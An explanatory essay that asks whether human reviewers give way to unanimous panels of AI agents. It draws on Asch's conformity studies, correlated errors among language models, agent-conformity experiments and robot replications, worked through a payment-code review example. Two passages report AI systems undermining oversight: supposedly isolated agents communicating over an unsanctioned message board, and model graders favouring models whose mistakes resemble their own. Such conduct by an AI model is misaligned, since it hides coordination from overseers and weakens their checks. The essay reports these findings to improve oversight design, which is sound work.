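# Do human overseers conform when outnumbered by agreeing AI agents?

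## Asch's experiments and the reviewer among AI systems

In human oversight of AI, a person checks what an AI system produces and stops it when it is wrong. The person may check a single system or a panel, meaning several AI systems that each judge the same case. A person who disagrees with a unanimous panel is in a position that social psychologists have studied since the early 1950s, using groups of people instead of AI systems. They use the term conformity for changing one's answer or behaviour to match that of a group. Whether overseers conform to AI systems matters because an overseer is most useful when the systems are wrong.

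Suppose a company has five AI agents review every change to its payment software. All five approve a change to how the software retries failed payments. The change also needs approval from a human reviewer, who reads the code and thinks it will charge the customer twice if the bank's confirmation arrives late. The reviewer can see the five approvals, and can either block the change or decide that the agents are more likely to be right and approve it.

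### The line experiment

The best-known evidence on people in this position comes from Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the full procedure. A male student joined a group of other students for what he took to be a test of eyesight. The experimenter showed them one card with a single line and another with three, and asked which of the three matched the single line in length. Everyone answered aloud in seating order, and this student sat next to last, so he heard nearly all the other answers before giving his own.

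The others, usually seven to nine people, were confederates who followed a script. On 6 of the 18 trials, including the first two, they gave the right answer, which helped them look trustworthy. On the other 12, called the critical trials, they all named the same wrong line, which differed from the correct length by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The confederates did not argue or act surprised when the student disagreed, and the experimenter wrote down every answer without comment.

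The task was easy. When 37 students judged the lines alone, they made errors on fewer than 1% of the critical comparisons. The 123 students who faced the confederates gave wrong answers on 36.8% of those comparisons.

Participants varied widely around that average. Of the 123, 29 never gave way and six gave way all twelve times. So about three quarters yielded at least once, and 95% defied the group at least once. According to the British Psychological Society, Richard Griggs checked 20 textbooks and found the 75% figure in 16 and the 95% figure in none.

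Many accounts put the rate of yielding at 32% instead of 37%. The online study guide Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* gives 32% and attributes it to Asch's 1951 report and a sample of 50 students. In *Culture and Conformity*, which statistically pools 133 experiments with the line task, Bond and Smith (1996) note that the 1951 report gave initial results and the 1956 monograph covered the full programme. The likeliest explanation is that 32% describes an early batch of students and 36.8% the whole sample. The gap is small. Bond and Smith calculate that chance alone could move the rate in another of Asch's early series by ten points either way, and the three colleges in the 1956 sample ranged from 33% to 43% without a significant difference between them. The better figure to use is 36.8%, because it rests on more people. It is a share of answers, whereas the study guide presents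 its 32% as a share of participants.

### What made the group stronger or weaker

Asch then changed one feature at a time, and several of the changes correspond to things that a designer of AI oversight could also change. The most obvious is the number of opponents, for which Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, gave these results:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
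| Wrong answers on critical trials | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 35.1% | 31.2% |

In Asch's experiments, a single opponent had little effect on people's answers, three had a large effect, and a dozen more added nothing. If AI agents influenced people in the same way, the payment company would gain little by cutting its panel from five agents to three.

Bond and Smith tried three curves for how influence changes with the number of opponents, using data from 97 American experiments. One, from the psychologists Tanford and Penrod, sets influence equal to exp(−4·exp(−N^1.75)), where N is the number of opponents. This gives 0.23 for one opponent, 0.87 for two and 0.996 for three, which is almost the curve's maximum of 1. The second curve keeps rising at a slowing pace, and the third is a straight line. All three fitted the experiments about equally well. The jump between one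 opponent and three is therefore well supported, at least in Asch's own series, but the later experiments cannot settle whether a tenth opponent adds anything.

Breaking the group's unanimity reduced errors far more than shrinking the group did. When Asch gave the student a partner who answered correctly, errors fell to a quarter of their usual rate. To test whether the partner helped by being right or simply by dissenting, Asch planted a dissenter who was also wrong. Errors fell by about a third when the dissenter chose a line closer to the truth than the group's, and to 9% when he chose one even further off. Evidently a dissenter can help someone judge independently without being good at the task, which is encouraging for anyone considering adding a contrary AI agent to a panel. But the partner's support had to continue. In one series, the partner answered correctly for six trials, during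 which 18 of 27 students were completely independent. When he then joined the majority, the students' errors rose at once to about the level of people who had never had a partner. Errors rose less if he left the room instead.

Asch also let some students answer in writing while the confederates kept speaking aloud, and errors dropped to 12.5%. This result deserves less weight than it usually gets, because only 14 students took part and all but one assumed the experimenter would compare their sheets with the others' answers anyway. Bond and Smith compared experiments where the group learned the participant's answer with 14 experiments where it did not, and found no significant difference.

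In a version with 18 students, the students erred more often when the group's answer was closer to the correct one. They erred on 57% of trials when the group was off by a quarter of an inch, 33% when it was off by half an inch, and 26% when it was off by three quarters. Asch considered even a quarter of an inch well above the smallest difference the eye can detect, so people became easier to sway while the task was still easy. He also hoped to find an error so large that nobody would accept it, but some students still agreed with the group when it was off by seven inches. The reviewer's suspicion about late bank confirmations is much less certain than a quarter-inch difference, and this evidence suggests it should be easier to shake.

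### Later replications

Asch tested young American men in the 1950s, and critics have argued, with some justification, that his result reflected its time. In Bond and Smith's 133 experiments, which covered 17 countries and 4,627 people, conformity in the American experiments had declined since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries whose culture puts the group before the individual. The average rate of yielding was 29%, and individual experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. The strict replications, with Asch's own lines and live confederates, averaged 25%. A British replication by Perrin and Spencer was near the bottom of the range, with participants joining the majority on one trial out of 396, according to Simply Psychology. They were students of engineering, mathematics and chemistry, and may have been used to trusting their own measurements. A professional code reviewer may well be more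 like them than like Asch's students, though nobody can tell from that one experiment whether the training or the decade made the difference.

Recent replications still find the effect. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, ran the experiment in Bern with five confederates and ten trials, six of them critical, and kept 202 participants for the analysis. Participants paid a flat 20 Swiss francs gave wrong answers on 33% of critical trials, compared with 25% for those who also earned one franc for each correct answer. A 2019 Bosnian replication, which the online register FORRT lists as successful under *Studies of independence and conformity*, found a rate of 35.4%.

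The reviewer of a payment system has more at stake than one franc, but whether higher stakes reduce conformity seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment by Baron and colleagues, in which 90 people identified figures they had briefly seen while two confederates gave wrong answers. A chance to win $20 for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. This is reasonable, since someone who badly wants to be right and cannot see the answer will pay more attention to what others think. The sample was small and other studies of payment have had mixed results, but it would be unwise to assume that a reviewer will resist a panel just because the decision is important.

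### Two kinds of influence

Asch interviewed his participants afterwards. Some who yielded had concluded that the group was probably right and their own eyes wrong. Others still saw the lines correctly but went along because they could not bear to be the odd one out. All who yielded underestimated how often they had done so.

Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* gave these two reasons their lasting names in 1955. Informational influence is going along with a group because its agreement looks like evidence that it is right. Normative influence is going along with a group to meet its expectations and avoid standing out or being rejected. The two usually occur together, and Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate them using 101 New York students, three opponents and 24 critical trials per person.

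Students who sat face to face with the confederates made 7.1 errors on average. Others, who sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and watched lights that they believed showed the other students' answers, made 5.9. Removing most of the social pressure therefore removed only a modest part of the errors, and Deutsch and Gerard attributed the rest largely to informational influence. In a third condition, also with partitions, the experimenters told the students that they were a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. Errors more than doubled, to 12.5. The prize for accuracy made the students less accurate, apparently because they felt an obligation to the others, which seven of the fifteen mentioned and nobody in the ordinary partition condition did.

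Deutsch and Gerard briefly considered what would happen if machines took the place of the other students. They wrote that a person who disagrees with a measuring or computing machine may well change their mind, but that one could hardly call that influence normative "except in the most indirect sense."

Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford developed the "computers are social actors" hypothesis in the 1990s. It holds that people apply social rules to computers out of habit, even though they know computers have no feelings. In one of Nass's experiments, people rated a computer's performance more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. If people are polite to one computer, they might also be reluctant to contradict five of them.

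The two views predict different things for a group of machines. If machines exert normative influence, people should sometimes give way even on easy questions where they can see that the machines are wrong, as Asch's students did. They should give way less when the machines do not learn their answer, and more when the machines seem human. If the influence is purely informational, people should almost never give way on easy questions, privacy should make no difference, and conformity should depend only on how competent the machines appear and how unsure the person is. Some findings fit both views. Capuano and Chekroun (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, cite an online quiz in which people conformed more to an assistant with a human voice than to one with a robotic voice or one that used text. The human voice may have created a social tie, or it may just have sounded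 better informed.

Normative pressure can also be indirect, a possibility Deutsch and Gerard left open. The reviewer at the payment company may feel nothing towards the five agents and still worry about the manager who will ask why the release is late when every agent had approved it. An experiment in which a participant sits alone with machines will mostly miss this pressure, because it comes from people.

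### Conformity, automation bias and justified deference

The reviewer could approve the change for several reasons, and the company's records would look the same in each case. The reviewer may have found the double charge, seen the five approvals and given in, which is conformity. Or the reviewer may have seen the approvals first and never read the retry code properly, and so had no judgment of their own to abandon. This is automation bias, which means following an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of checking the case oneself. It has appeared repeatedly in experiments with single systems, so it doesn't require a group.

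The reviewer may also be right to give way. Five competent readers are unlikely to all miss a double charge unless they tend to miss the same things, and a reviewer who knows the agents' record may reasonably conclude that the suspicion was mistaken. Such deference is a justified form of informational influence. Asch's design excluded such cases, because the group was always wrong on the trials that counted. In real reviewing the panel is often right, and a reviewer who never changed their mind would block a lot of good code. Deference becomes a problem when the reviewer accepts AI advice that is wrong, which is called overreliance.

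Researchers separate these cases with a two-step measure. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, then gives a final answer. The experimenter knows the correct answer and can see whether the participant's answer changed after the advice. Researchers use this to calculate the self-reliance rate (RSR in some papers), which is the share of correct first answers that people keep when the AI advice is wrong.

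In an invented example, the five agents approve 40 faulty changes. The reviewer marks 30 of them as faulty before seeing the approvals and still marks 24 afterward. The self-reliance rate is 24 out of 30, or 80%. The catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer stops, falls from 75% to 60%. The self-reliance rate should be reported with the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the advice is right, because someone who ignored all advice would have perfect self-reliance but learn nothing from good agents. Asch did not collect first answers, but since almost everyone judges the lines correctly when alone, his 36.8% conformity rate is roughly equivalent to a self-reliance rate of 63%.

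Deutsch and Gerard's experiment had already exposed a weakness in the two-step measure. In some conditions, the students wrote down their own answer before they learned the others'. Behind the partitions, this cut errors from 5.9 to 1.4, even though the students knew they would keep the sheet and throw it away. When they wrote on a pad that they wiped clean after every trial, errors fell only to 3.9. Recording a first answer makes people stick to it, so an experiment that asks for one will probably find less yielding than occurs among reviewers who see the approvals as soon as they open the file. Asking for a first answer also makes participants examine the case before they see any advice, which largely rules out automation bias in reviewers who would otherwise not have looked.

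## How much agreement among AI systems is worth as evidence

A reviewer who defers to five agreeing agents may be right to do so. How much their agreement should count depends on how accurate the reviewer and the agents are and, to a surprising degree, on whether the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

### The odds that the panel is right

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) provides realistic accuracy figures. Participants predicted, for example, whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 a year. Working alone, they were right 64% of the time. They then saw advice from AI systems that were each right 70% of the time.

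Suppose a reviewer with that accuracy thinks a change is faulty, while five systems with that accuracy all approve it. Suppose also that sound and faulty changes are equally common, that nobody is better at judging one kind than the other, and that the reviewer's mistakes have no connection with the systems' mistakes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives the odds that the panel is right:

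odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the panel is right ÷ chance of the evidence if the panel is wrong)

The odds that the panel is right start at 1 to 1, so the final odds depend only on the evidence, which is the reviewer's dissent and the panel's unanimity. The dissent is a mistake if the panel is right and correct if the panel is wrong. Since the reviewer is wrong 36% of the time and right 64% of the time, the dissent multiplies the odds by 0.36 ÷ 0.64, or 0.5625. The weight of the panel's unanimity depends on how the systems err.

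If they err independently, all five are right with probability 0.7^5 = 0.168 and all five are wrong with probability 0.3^5 = 0.00243, so they are 69.2 times as likely to all be right as to all be wrong. Multiplying by 0.5625 gives odds of 38.9 to 1, so the panel is right with probability 38.9 ÷ 39.9, or about 97%.

If the five AI systems on the panel are copies of one system, their agreement counts as a single opinion. The likelihood ratio is then 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 0.5625 gives odds of 1.31 to 1, so the probability that the panel is right is 1.31 ÷ 2.31, or about 57%.

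Now suppose they act as copies half the time and independently the other half:

- All five are right with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.168 = 0.434.
- All five are wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.00243 = 0.151.
- The ratio is 2.87, and the odds are 2.87 × 0.5625 = 1.61 to 1.
- The panel is right with probability 1.61 ÷ 2.61, or about 62%.

The answer is much closer to 57% than to 97% because copies always agree, whereas five independent systems of this accuracy all agree only 17% of the time. When a reviewer sees a unanimous panel, the systems have therefore probably acted as copies. Even if they did so only one time in ten, the figure would fall from 97% to 79%.

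Adding more systems makes this worse. With copying half the time, the probability is 64% for a unanimous panel of three, 62% for five and 58% for ten, because independent systems are less likely to all agree as the panel grows. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) connect this kind of result with earlier work on a "paradox of unanimity", in which overwhelming agreement becomes less reassuring if a systematic failure is possible. They also point out that a panel whose members are all wrong looks exactly like one whose members are all right. Experiments they cite suggest that people often treat connected sources as independent.

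In all three cases the panel is more likely to be right than this reviewer, so the reviewer would do better to defer. A more accurate reviewer should trust their own judgment if they are right more than 70% of the time when the systems are copies, 74% when they act as copies half the time, and 98.6% when they are independent. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time should therefore defer to five independent systems but not to five that act as copies half the time, even though the screen shows five approvals in both cases.

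A reviewer who believes the panel is probably right may still have good reason to block a change. Blocking a sound change causes a delay, while approving a faulty one leads to refunds and angry customers. Blocking makes sense when the harm from a faulty change, divided by the harm from a delay, exceeds the odds that the panel is right. For the 64% reviewer, a faulty change would have to be about 39 times as harmful as a delay if the systems are independent, but only 1.6 times as harmful if they act as copies half the time. A double charge could easily do 1.6 times as much harm as a delay.

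The calculation assumes that sound and faulty changes are equally common. Most changes that reach a reviewer are probably sound, and if sound ones outnumber faulty ones by nine to one, all these odds rise ninefold. The calculation also treats the reviewer's opinion as one vote with a known average accuracy, but a reviewer who can trigger the double charge in a test doesn't need to count votes.

### How often language models share mistakes

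Language models can share errors even when different companies built them, so their answers are not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

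Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using 130 models and a measure that corrects for the agreement two accurate models would reach by chance. They also had models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the graded model's accuracy. The agents at the payment company may therefore be too lenient with a change that a similar model wrote.

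Several groups have since tried to express the problem as a number of votes. They start from the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors have no connection and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same cases. If n models have an average correlation of ρ, their votes contain roughly as much information as this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A group of n models counts as n independent votes when the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, and as a single vote when ρ is 1. For any positive ρ, the group never counts as more than 1 ÷ ρ votes, however many models it includes.

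Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. Their models included three recent commercial ones from competing companies. Similar estimates exist for product labels in online shops (*SynthAVE*, 2026), questions about images (*Hidden Clones*, 2026) and rough numerical guesses (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, 2026).

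| Source | Panel | Average error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges built from 5 small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 17 models that read images | 0.53 across families, 0.67 within | 2.9 (by a different formula) |
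| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 guesses from different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |

Every panel was worth fewer than four votes, even though the tasks have little in common. The three commercial models are the most relevant to the payment company, since a company with money at stake would probably buy the best models it could. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between leading models from different companies as between several models from Google. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, so the choice of models for a panel matters.

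The difficulty of the questions explains little of the models' tendency to fail together. Kohli simulated independent judges that had the same success rates as the real ones on easy, medium and hard items. On the main set of questions, the simulated majority was right about 94% of the time and the real majority 72%, and difficulty accounted for only 7% of the shortfall. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between leading models barely changed on one set of questions and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. A more serious objection to Kohli's main result is that the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and on some items those people were almost evenly split. However, the nine models were also worth about two votes on a separate test with firm answers. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help, and it slightly increased the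 correlation on the sentence task.

These correlations can be used in the earlier calculation because, when systems act as copies for some share of the time, the correlation between their errors equals that share. The 62% case corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. With the correlations of 0.21 and 0.56 from Hossain and colleagues, the panel would be right 71% and 61% of the time.

But real models do not switch at random between copying and independence, and Kohli's data suggest that their agreement is worth more than this. The nine models gave a unanimous answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99% of their unanimous answers. Models agree most readily on easy items, which is why their unanimous verdicts were right ten times as often as they were wrong. If a reviewer who is right 64% of the time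 disagreed with such a verdict, and the reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to the models', the odds that the verdict was right would be 10 × 0.5625, or 5.6 to 1, which is a probability of 85%. The copying model therefore probably understates the value of a panel's agreement, but the assumption of independence is much further from the truth. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independence would have predicted fewer than one.

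When models fail together, they also often give the same wrong answer, so a reviewer would see no sign of the error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models on legal questions, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of the 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, including most of those the vote got wrong.

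A panel can outperform its best member, as the one in *SynthAVE* did, and a company may not know in advance which of its models is best. The evidence supports only the conclusion that a reviewer should count five approvals from similar models as about two.

### How agents come to agree by copying one another

The models in those tests answered separately. When agents can read one another's answers, they may also agree because they copy. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; later version in *Science Advances*, 2026) studied this with a choice that had no right answer. The researchers randomly assigned each agent in a group one of two opinions. One agent at a time then saw a list of all the other agents' current opinions and chose again.

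Nearly all the models they tested followed the same rule. If m is the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second, the chance that an agent picks the first is:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and β is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. With β at 0, an agent chooses at random. Suppose three quarters of the group hold the first opinion, so m is 0.5. With β at 1, the next agent picks that opinion 73% of the time, slightly less than its current share, so the majority tends to disappear. With β at 2, the agent picks it 88% of the time, and the majority grows.

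In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, and agents running on two weaker models never did. The agents' tendency to follow the majority usually weakened as groups grew, so each model had a group size beyond which agreement became impractical: about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. These models are now old, and newer ones may well agree in larger groups, since the limit rose steeply with ability. A panel of five is far below even the lowest limit. Neither option the agents chose between was better, so even their complete agreement carried no information for a reviewer about which to choose.

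Agents usually have some view of their own, and in a follow-up De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added this to the formula as a bias h:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. When agents are strongly drawn to the majority view and have only a weak bias of their own, a group can get stuck on an opinion that it would have rejected from an even start. Groups running on Google's Gemma 3 27B always came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels, even when most agents began on the other side. On a question about how to classify gender, they settled on one view from an even start, but when 90% of the agents began with the opposite view, nearly every run ended with that opposite view. By the researchers' formula, groups of Gemma agents could get stuck in this way on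 more than 60% of the opinion pairs, and groups running on ChatGPT on about 30%.

In one run, a group of 50 agents adopted a new opinion after the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds, and the group kept that opinion after the researchers removed the added agents. "Misalignment" here means only that a group ends up opposed to its own usual choice, since most of these questions are matters of opinion. The experiments show that a group's starting point can decide what it agrees on, but they cannot show how often it would agree on a factual mistake.

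Versions of Asch's experiment with AI participants come closer to that. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) showed models simple pictures of lines, colours or dots, along with wrong answers from supposed earlier participants. Models that were almost perfect alone became much less accurate, and some followed the group nearly every time when shown ten wrong answers. Models conformed more when the pictures were harder. They conformed much less when a fifth of the listed answers were correct, as Asch's students did when they had a partner who answered correctly.

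Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found a smaller effect with 12 open models and nine sets of questions, including a text version of Asch's lines. When seven peers all gave the same wrong answer, models switched to it on 13.3% of trials, or 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. One model conformed on 41% of trials and no other on more than 17%, so the choice of model matters a great deal. The rate rose to 17.4% when the researchers told the models that they and the agreeing peers were all AI assistants, as is usual on a panel. A single correct ally from the same group as the majority made no difference, unlike in Asch's experiments and those of Bellina and colleagues. BenchForm, from *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), is a standard benchmark for this behaviour.

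Suppose the payment company's agents post their reviews in a shared thread. The first agent misses the double charge and approves. The second has a slight doubt but sees the approval and approves as well, and by the time the fifth agent reviews the code, it can read four approvals. The human reviewer then sees five votes that may rest on one reading of the code. Keeping the agents apart should prevent this, but separation can fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the independent evaluator METR, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

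A company can check its own records for signs of either problem. Independent systems disagree often, even when each is accurate. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that among 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, at least two will disagree with the rest in 61% of cases. If the systems on a panel disagree much less often than their accuracy predicts, they are probably sharing mistakes or copying one another. Systems also agree more on easy cases, so the company would have to account for difficulty first.

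### The catch rate and the errors that every system shares

The reviewer's value to the company depends on the catch rate, which has two parts. Let d be the chance that the reviewer spots an error when working alone, and q the chance that the reviewer, having spotted it, then yields to the panel. Then:

catch rate = d(1 − q)

In the earlier example of 40 faulty changes, d was 75% and q was 20%, so the catch rate was 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%. 1 − q is the self-reliance rate, which Tsuchiya, Baba and others have measured with AI panels. The formula assumes that the reviewer examines the case before giving way. A reviewer who sees five approvals and skips the code lowers d rather than raising q, and a company won't fix that by making its reviewers more stubborn.

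If the systems fail on different cases, most errors made by one system can be caught without a human reviewer. When one agent misses the double charge and another objects, the company knows where to look. The human is the last check on errors that every system misses. At 70% accuracy, five independent systems would all approve only two or three out of 1,000 faulty changes. Five systems that act as copies of one another half the time would all approve 151. A reviewer who catches 64% of faulty changes (d = 64%) and never yields to the agents would stop 97 of those 151, while one who yields half the time would stop 48.

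Overseers are likely to catch a smaller share of the errors that every system makes than of other errors. Asch's experiments suggest that people give way most when nobody else dissents, so q should be at its highest when all the systems agree. The value of d may also be below its average, because some of the cases that every system gets wrong are hard for people too.

But people do notice things that AI reviewers miss. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave. In 109 of 139 cases (78%) where people and AI had reviewed the same file, the people caught something the AI had missed. The researchers then gave the files to three AI reviewers and checked whether they raised 1,912 concerns that people had raised. The best reviewer found 3.9% of them, and all three together found 6.9%. This comparison overstates the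 human advantage, because the list contained only concerns that people had found, and an AI comment counted only if it made the same point. Many of the concerns were also about whether a rule should exist at all, which is a different kind of judgment from finding a fault in payment code. Still, the result is good evidence that adding a second and third AI reviewer can leave most of what people catch undetected.

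People also seem to share fewer mistakes than AI models do. Kohli estimated that ten human judgments on the sentence task were worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models provided, although this estimate treated the people as interchangeable.

On the numbers at the start, the 64% reviewer would be right more often by always deferring to a unanimous panel. But q would then be 100%, and even a reviewer who was good at spotting shared errors would catch none, so the company would gain nothing from the review. The reviewer's dissent is most useful as a reason to check the case again. A reviewer who thinks the agents are probably right about the retry code can still report the suspected double charge and ask for a test.

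## Experiments with groups of robots, computers and virtual characters

A reviewer who has spotted an error may still defer to machines that missed it. The earliest evidence on how often this happens comes from repeats of Asch's conformity experiment with robots in place of the confederates. Adults mostly ignored the robots when the right answer was obvious and followed them more often when it was less obvious, though still less than Asch's students had followed other students.

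### Robots and easy questions

One of the first attempts came from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. *A peer pressure experiment* (Brandstetter, Racz and colleagues, 2014) found that people conformed to a group of humans but not to a group of robots. *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016) gives a fuller account. The two papers share a set-up and most of their authors, and probably describe the same sessions, so it is safer to count them as one result.

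Each student took the last of five seats, with either four actors or four Nao robots, a small humanoid model, in the others. Each robot wore its own outfit and played recordings of one of the actors' voices. The researchers had tested 107 sets of lines on people working alone, and picked 15 that caused many errors and 15 that almost nobody got wrong. They also added a language task, in which the group gave irregular verbs a regular past tense, such as "runned". Everyone had a different verb, so a student could copy the pattern but not the word.

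The actors changed the students' answers, but the robots had no detectable effect. With verbs that have only an irregular past tense, students used the regular ending 6% of the time alone, 11% with robots and 27% with actors. With verbs that allow both forms, such as "dive" ("dived" or "dove"), the figures were 39%, 43% and 59%. On the easy lines, students made errors 2% of the time alone and 1% with robots. Only 19 students sat with the robots, so the small rises on the verbs could be chance or a weak effect.

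*Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) summarises a similar result from 2016 by Masahiro Shiomi and Norihiro Hagita, at the Japanese research institute ATR. They suspected that robots might exert more pressure if they behaved like a group, so in one condition the robots coordinated their movements, each looking at the one before it and then at the next. Whether or not the robots coordinated, people's answers did not differ significantly from those of people working alone.

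Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, followed Asch more closely, using the same 18 trials and line lengths. They randomly assigned 60 adults, 20 per condition, to answer alone, after three human confederates, or after three Nao robots. The robots blinked, moved their fingers and sometimes looked at the participant after answering.

Human confederates clearly lowered the odds of a correct answer on critical trials (the number of right answers for each wrong one), to about a fifth of the odds for people answering alone, and 83% of the wrong answers matched the group's. With robots, the odds were slightly higher than for people alone, but chance easily explains the difference.

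The robots may still have had a small influence. Vollmer and colleagues calculated that an experiment of this size had a 78% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect, so it could easily have missed a small one. The margin of error on their estimate for the robots runs from a 37% cut in the odds of a correct answer to more than a doubling. For someone who is right 95% of the time alone, a 37% cut in the odds would mean being right about 92% of the time, while the effect of the human confederates would mean about 79%. The experiment therefore rules out robots having as much influence as people on this task, but the robots could still have caused a few extra errors in every hundred answers.

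Children responded differently when Vollmer and colleagues tested 43 pupils aged seven to nine, 22 of them with the robots and 21 alone. Those with the robots made more errors on critical trials, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. They did no worse on the trials where the robots were right, so distraction alone does not explain the errors. The study had no group of children facing human confederates, so it cannot show whether children yielded more or less to robots than they would have to people.

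The children may also have thought that the adult who ran the session backed the robots. Vollmer and colleagues point out that robots usually belong to someone and may carry that person's influence. The reviewer at the payment company could similarly think that a senior manager backs the agents he or she chose. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, object that social robots are more likely to be outnumbered by people than to outnumber them.

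In a larger experiment, adults did make errors on the easy lines. Elson, Merino and Derrick, in *Investigating Conformity and the Role of Personality in a Visual Decision Task*, had 119 students join what looked like a video call with seven robots, which all answered before the student did. The students' errors work out at 11% of critical trials, versus 32% for the early batch of Asch's students that the paper used for comparison. Just over half the students made no errors, compared with a quarter of Asch's.

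Eight of the 119 students (7%) made 43% of the errors. This may help explain why smaller experiments found no effect. If about 7% of adults yield heavily to robots, about one in four groups of 20 would include no such person.

However, Elson and colleagues did not test anyone alone, and they counted every wrong answer on a critical trial, even if it differed from the robots' answer. Students doing an on-screen test for course credit probably make some careless mistakes, so 11% likely overstates the robots' influence. But if these students would have been as accurate alone as Asch's were, carelessness would explain wrong answers on only about 1% of critical trials.

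### Harder questions

Salomons and colleagues suspected that the robots in the earlier experiments had failed to sway participants because participants could see the right answer and had no particular reason to trust a robot over their own eyes. They therefore chose a task with no obvious answer, based on the card game Dixit. In each round, the participant and three robots saw a word and six whimsical drawings, and each chose the drawing that best fitted the word. The robots were MyKeepons, snowman-shaped toys 15 centimetres tall.

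In each of 20 rounds, the 30 participants chose a card and then had a chance to change it. Between the two steps, 15 of them saw how many players had picked each card, while the other 15 saw only the cards. A fourth robot, on a screen, then announced the correct card. In six of the rounds, the three robots all chose a plausible card that differed from the participant's.

Participants who could see the robots' choices switched to the robots' card in 28.9% of those rounds, compared with 5.6% for the control group, who could not see them. Ten of the 15 participants who saw the choices switched at least once, compared with three of the 15 in the control group. People sometimes change their minds with no group to influence them, and without a control group those changes would look like conformity.

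The fifth of the six rounds turned out to be easy. The word was "control", every participant chose a drawing of a hand holding a tornado, and nobody switched. Salomons and colleagues take this as a sign that pressure from robots does not sway people who feel sure. But the robots were right in only three of the six rounds, so by the fifth most participants had probably seen them make a mistake, and may have ignored them for that reason instead.

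Experiments with harder versions of the line task also found some influence. Kyrlitsias, Michael-Grigoriou and colleagues (2020), in *Social Conformity in Immersive Virtual Environments*, put 38 people in a virtual room with four computer-generated characters and showed each set of lines for only five seconds. They used six sets twice, once with the characters answering correctly and once with them answering incorrectly. On average, people made about 1.5 more errors across the six sets when the characters were wrong. The characters' right answers probably prevented some errors, so this difference overstates how many errors their wrong answers caused.

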